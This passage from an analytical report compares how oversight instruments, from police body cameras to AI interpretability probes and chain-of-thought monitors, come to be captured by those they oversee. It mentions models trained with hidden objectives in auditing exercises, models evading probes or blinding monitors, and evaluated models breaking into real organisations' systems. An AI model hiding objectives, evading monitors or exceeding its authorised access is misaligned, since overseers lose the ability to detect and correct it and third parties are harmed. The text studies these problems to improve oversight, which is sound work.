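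Chen and colleagues demonstrated that probe readings are possible, but no company is publicly known to use them for advertising or for screening customers or job applicants, so their use against users is still conjecture. Most companies can profile people more easily by having a model read the conversation and guess. A probe takes almost no compute to run and leaves no written guess for a regulator to find, but it requires access to the model's activations. A company has that access if it runs an open model itself, but usually not if it rents a closed one. A ban on probes alone would therefore do little to protect users from profiling.

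Readings about users can also be unflattering and hard to dispute. In one of the Mythos 5 transcripts, a writer furious about drafting errors swore at the model. The model's visible reasoning described his criticisms as legitimate, but the natural language autoencoder's output described him as manipulative and abusive. If a company suspended accounts based on such descriptions, the writer would have no statement in the model's visible text to dispute, and the tool might have made the description up. Workplace logs of AI use raise the same problem when the user is an employee.

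### Alignment methods as a censor's tools

Methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb could also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods, which developers use to make models behave as intended, work equally well no matter who decides what behaviour is intended. They worry mainly about governments and the companies that train large models. Because societies disagree about the limits of free speech, Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people's private interests at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

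They compare three groups of methods by what a censor would need and how deep the change would go:

| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Expertise | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The original training process | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Further training on preferences or rules | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
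| Hidden instructions and output filters | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

Filtering the training data is the most thorough method, because a model that was never trained on text about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the facts later. Hidden instructions take minutes to change, but the model retains the information it is instructed to avoid.

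China has used methods from every row. Since August 2023 its rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove problematic material from their training data. The internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched a chatbot called Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Some Western models also give censored answers when a user writes in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has already been censored.

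Ball and Hackemann's main corporate example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon moved towards his views, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led it to praise Hitler. This is good evidence that one person can easily redirect a widely used model, but that the easiest method gives him poor control over the result.

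The censorship is documented, but nearly all of the evidence concerns methods other than interpretability: data filtering, training, hidden instructions and output filters. No one created those methods to check on a powerful party, so a government that uses them to suppress criticism is not capturing an oversight instrument.

Probes and steering could serve the same purpose. Naseem describes research that uses steering to move a model's answers towards particular cultural or philosophical perspectives. A censor could adapt this method, but a government that can already dictate the training data and what the model must refuse has little need to. Ball and Hackemann also acknowledge that governments can simply ban a foreign model, as China does. In democracies, courts and constitutions restrain the state, though in the United States the right to free speech might protect a company that slants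 its own model.

### Steering that users could not see

The nearest real case came from Anthropic, a company known for its interpretability research. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced measures to make the model less useful for building advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), that these measures would "not be visible to the user". The model would keep answering, but methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors or light retraining would make it less effective. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

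Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Those developers are also its competitors, and its terms of service already barred them from using Claude to build competing models. Whatever the motive, a researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether her idea was bad or the model had limited its help.

After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic would now send flagged requests to an older model and tell the user. In a longer explanation, also quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had chosen hidden measures because visible ones take longer to get right, since people can probe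 them for weaknesses.

Anthropic disclosed its plan to secretly weaken answers, though only in a 319-page card. The card listed steering as only one of several possible methods, and it isn't clear that Anthropic ever used steering for this purpose. The disclosure allowed researchers to object. A developer that said nothing could have kept such measures in place for much longer.

### Giving outsiders the tools

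The best argument for spreading interpretability tools comes from exercises in which investigators look for a planted fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not.

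The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. A later automated exercise gives better evidence of that. AI investigators with a natural language autoencoder outperformed those using other methods at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. In both exercises somebody had planted a fault, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, which makes it harder for her to decide when to stop looking.

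Barez and colleagues call interpretability "inherently dual-use", because steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it, and publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests can help attackers bypass those refusals. They still favour open research, since it lets outsiders repeat a developer's analysis and find mistakes in it. They would make exceptions for the details of some safety-critical behaviours, and they want researchers to give developers a chance to fix a weakness before publishing it.

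Open research gives outsiders interpretability methods, but not access to closed models. They can build probes for any model whose weights they can download, and so can a lender that wants to profile its customers. To check a closed model, they need the developer to give them access to its activations. Wider access for auditors would therefore help most with closed models, where censors and profilers would gain little power because they would still be shut out.

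An auditor with that access could build her own probes after training and keep them secret from the developer, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings without warning the factories. Her probes could expose a model that had learned to satisfy only the developer's probes, but they might miss one that had learned to evade probes in general. She would therefore also need the training records to check whether the developer had ever used probe scores as a reward.

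## What the cases share and where they differ

The instruments differ in who holds the record, who pays, who may read it and who decides what happens next. The last two columns describe how each instrument has been or could be captured, and the evidence for this.

| Instrument | Custodian | Payer | Who may read the raw record | Who decides what follows | Form of capture | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
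| Police body cameras | Police department | The public | The department and prosecutors; others on request or by court order | Head of the police | Withholding, false assurance | Documented in New York |
| Truck drivers' logs | Trucking company | Trucking company | Company, driver, inspectors | Company on the road; regulator for violations | Redirection | Documented, but nobody knows how common |
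| Transparency reports and safety frameworks | Company | Company | Company | Company | Withholding, false assurance | Single episodes documented; lasting capture argued |
| Incident reports | Hospital or AI developer | Hospital or AI developer | Managers; authorities see part | Mostly managers | False assurance, withholding | Ignored reports and withheld logs documented; capture argued |
| Factory audits | Factory and auditor | Usually the factory | Factory and auditor | Customer or state regulator | False assurance | Documented |
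| Outside audits of AI developers | Developer | Usually the developer | Auditor, within the contract | Mostly the developer | False assurance | Argued |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Developer | Developer | Developer and invited outsiders | Developer | False assurance, withholding | Blinding the monitor demonstrated; capture argued |
| Interpretability | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, and invited outsiders | Whoever runs the model | False assurance, redirection | Evading probes and profiling users demonstrated; capture argued |

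### Where each form appears

In every row, the overseen party holds at least part of the raw record, so custody alone can't explain why New York's police hid evidence while trucking companies used their records to push drivers.

Custodians tend to withhold records that anyone could understand and only they can release. Nobody needs an expert to interpret a video of officers handcuffing a dying man, or a list of the most viewed links on Facebook, so a custodian who wants to hide what such records show has to refuse or delay their release. Much of a model's chain of thought is also in plain English, so whoever holds it faces the same temptation to withhold it.

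False assurance occurs with instruments that give outsiders a verdict instead of the record, such as the Karachi factory's certificate and the New York supervisors' approval of their officers' stops. Who pays matters most for these instruments, because whoever produces the verdict may want to be hired again. It matters less for cameras, since the public paid for New York's and the police still kept the footage.

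Redirection requires a record that reveals something about the people it was meant to protect, and an overseen party with some power over those people. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records *from* an algorithmic system, such as logs of what its users did, and records *about* it, such as documentation of how its developer built and tested it. Test results are mostly about the system. When an evaluator tells a model to break into a copy of a hospital's network, the results contain no real patient data. A log of a loan officer's decisions or a user's conversations describes someone the company might want to dismiss or charge more. Redirection is therefore a much greater risk for user and worker data than for test results, although a test record can still identify the engineer who reported a problem.

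Records about a system can even help workers. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of an employer that tracks how often staff tap their badges at the office door. If the employer has to document the thresholds it uses, staff have a better chance of discovering and challenging them.

The overseen party usually also decides what to do about the findings. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, object that independent evaluators of AI "can look and warn, but not stop". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. That would make it much harder to withhold information from evaluators, but they would still depend on somebody else to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a model and to state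 whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. The figure they most want is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

### Plans, habits and rituals

Deliberate capture is the simplest explanation for these cases. If it is right, people intervene when a record threatens them, so they treat bad news differently from good news, and someone's emails or orders may show why.

Zhu prefers another explanation for the unannounced changes to safety frameworks, one that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called decoupling. Organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect, such as a safety department, because they would look negligent without them. Daily work then carries on independently of these structures. Comparing the two closely would embarrass everybody, so managers and the outsiders who are supposed to supervise them avoid doing it. Nobody has to lie, and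 most of the people involved may believe that the structures work. If this explanation is right, checking should be lax everywhere, even in organisations with nothing to hide.

In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power described auditing as a ritual that spreads because it comforts people. In his account, auditors drift towards checking that an organisation has a system of controls because this is easier than checking the work itself. His account predicts that audits will survive even when few people believe them, and that a scandal will lead to more auditing. But it fits almost any audit, so it is hard to test. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby acknowledges that Power's terms have had extraordinary success in the social sciences and in journalism, but, as her title indicates, she disputes that an audit society exists.

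Facebook's shelved report fits deliberate capture best, because leaked emails show the motive. Parts of New York's record also fit it, since somebody chose to end the Richards video at the gunshots and a judge found bad faith in the Trawick case. But the supervisors who approved every stop in the court monitor's sample did not need an order from a chief. They could watch the video, tick the box and do nothing more, as decoupling predicts.

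The safety frameworks are harder to classify. Under Zhu's strict standard, developers left 74% of commitment removals unannounced, compared with 62% of additions and 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Either deliberate capture or decoupling would produce that pattern. Anthropic's openness about its pause promise is evidence against a plan to hide bad news, but it doesn't rule out concealment elsewhere.

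Gujarat offers the best test, because Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives and measured what happened. The old system looked like the ritual Power describes. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement, so its reviews were mostly a formality. But some of the same audit firms reported more pollution at factories that couldn't choose or pay them. Ritual alone doesn't explain this, because the firms knew how to audit honestly and did so when they had a financial reason to.

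The causes also reinforce each other. Reports become easy to fake once a regulator stops reading them, and the regulator then has little reason to start again because most of them are fake. If decoupling or ritual is part of the problem, replacing dishonest people won't be enough, because their successors will inherit the same forms and the same reasons not to look closely.

### When having a procedure counts as compliance

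Organisations can also influence what the law requires of them. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied this in American laws against discrimination at work. Employers introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. People inside the organisations came to treat these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too. The researchers call this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that the law regulates help to determine its content.

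One study tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the people suing lacked clout, and when the legal theory required a ruling on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

Some of those judges may have been right, since a good grievance procedure can reduce discrimination. Edelman and colleagues object to judges treating the procedure as proof of compliance even when there is evidence of discrimination.

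It is also hard to observe whether an AI developer manages catastrophic risk well, and a user who wants to challenge the developer has little power. A judge or regulator who can't assess a model might reasonably look instead for the teams, auditors and committees that the White House accord calls for. California's SB 53 has the same effect more directly, by requiring developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. This comparison extrapolates from employment law, though, and a court with good technical experts might ask harder questions.

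### Problems with the comparison

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often oversight instruments fail. They can also make a harmless feature look like a cause. Suppose the overseen party holds the record for 900 of 1,000 instruments, and 5% are captured whoever holds the record. That gives 45 captured instruments where the overseen party holds the record and 5 where someone else does. Anyone who studied only those 50 failures would find that the overseen party held the record in 90% of them, and might wrongly blame custody.

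Testing whether custody matters also requires cases in which the instrument worked. Chicago's civilian board and NASA's reporting system are two such cases, but they aren't a representative sample either.

The study by Rosenbacke and colleagues has the opposite problem. They coded fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and the rules that halt trading when share prices move too fast. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But a rule that one party adopted and everyone else ignored would have had little chance of getting onto the list, so the finding offers only limited encouragement to a developer that wants to act alone.

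*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of this bias by comparing American audit systems in fields such as finance, health and transport, rather than only scandals. Wherever the audited party chose and paid an outside auditor, the auditor needed accreditation, which the White House accord does not require. Raji and colleagues conclude that if a company selects and pays its auditor, sets the scope and has little obligation to act on the results, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one. They admit that their survey is also selective.

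AI also differs from the police, trucking and clothing factory cases in ways that limit the comparison. Both the model and the company that owns it need oversight. A police officer may learn where his camera is pointing, but his department can't put him through a million shifts and reinforce whatever looked best on video. Developers train models in much this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to that process.

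AI records are also easy to copy and search. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. No police department could review that many videos by hand in a few weeks. Being able to search records this quickly should make AI oversight easier, but in this case only Anthropic could run the search.

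On the other hand, few outsiders can interpret the records. A juror can form an opinion from a video, but not from a list of activations. An overseer may then depend on the developer for both the evidence and its explanation, like the regulator in the soft capture model who relies on the firm's own signal.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and finds the worst combination in the leading developers' voluntary commitments, which have the largest gap in capability and the weakest institutions. It notes that no outside mechanism takes over if a developer's internal governance fails. Since that assessment in April 2026, the American government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This shows that an outside party can stop a developer, but the government used export controls, not the voluntary commitments.

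### Safeguards and their costs

**Random assignment and central payment** have the best evidence, from the randomised trial in Gujarat. Raji and colleagues review research that points the same way. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

The evidence for auditor rotation alone is more mixed, because a new auditor has to learn about the company, or the AI model, from scratch. A lottery could also send biologists to test a model's hacking skills, so it should draw only from evaluators qualified for the test.

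These reforms cost money, and the companies under audit have little reason to want them. In Gujarat the new fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying. Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 but didn't introduce it until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors to factories, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits across the state have become more accurate.

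**Back-checks** were part of the same trial, so their separate effect is unknown. But an auditor on a flat fee earns the same whether he measures the pollution or invents the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimated that measuring properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, more than the average rise in the fee. The extra money alone therefore gave him no reason to measure anything, but the risk of getting caught probably did.

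The evidence from American finance is weaker. One study in Raji and colleagues' review found that auditors the national oversight board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, who were mostly abroad, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

Back-checks require paying for some of the work twice. This might be less of a burden in AI than in Gujarat, because a second evaluator can run the same test on an identical copy of the model. However, the developer would have to keep the exact version the first evaluator tested, and the second evaluator would need some way to confirm that she had it.

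**Enumerated changes**, the lists that Zhu wants developers to publish with each revised framework, take much less work. The evidence for them is limited but plausible. Across eight revisions, developers that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced (a rank correlation of −0.58). The length of the account was more weakly correlated with that share (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

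Writing the list would take some staff time. Outsiders could check it against the text, and a nonprofit called the Midas Project already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. But a list can only reveal that a developer has weakened a promise, not prevent the developer from weakening it.

There is no experimental evidence for **separate custody**. The best evidence is the contrast between New York's review board, which had to ask the police for footage, and Chicago's, which could log in and watch it. The two cities differ in many other ways, but access very likely made some difference. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Auditors don't always need to hold the material themselves. For example, the US standards institute tests face recognition systems through a software interface,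 which protects the companies' models.

Every extra copy can leak. That may be acceptable for test results, but a second archive of users' private conversations would give hackers another target, and the new custodian might misuse it too. A developer could reduce this risk by depositing only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anybody alters the file. Zhu stored one for each framework in his collection. An investigator who later obtained a log could check whether anybody had edited it since the deposit, but not whether the developer had left something out before then.

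**Protection for those who report** also rests on case evidence. Pilots have been willing to report to NASA, while some NHS staff say fear of blame discourages them from reporting. The drawback is that some people escape a punishment they deserve. Most passengers would probably accept that a pilot who broke a rule by accident keeps her licence, but the same protection for an executive who ignored a warning would be harder to defend.

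Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an independent supervisor see the names of employees who challenge a decision. They compare this with the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Keeping names secret would help less in a small team.

Outside investigators need protection too. Raji and colleagues mention Instagram's legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and subpoenas that the face recognition company Clearview AI sent to civil society groups. But complete immunity for anyone who collects platform data would also protect people who misuse it, as Cambridge Analytica did. Raji and colleagues instead suggest professional standards, under which auditors could have limited legal liability but could lose their credentials if they sold the data or failed to secure it.

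Limits on secondary use have the weakest support. The American ban on harassing truckers through their logging devices is too narrow to protect a driver who stays in his bunk. NASA's promise to pilots is easier to trust because NASA removes their names before most reports reach anyone who could punish them. This suggests that keeping personal data from managers works better than giving it to them and forbidding them to use it.

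Strict limits would also block good uses, such as measuring truckers' unpaid waiting time. The rule could allow any use a driver agrees to, but his employer could then press him to agree to bad ones.
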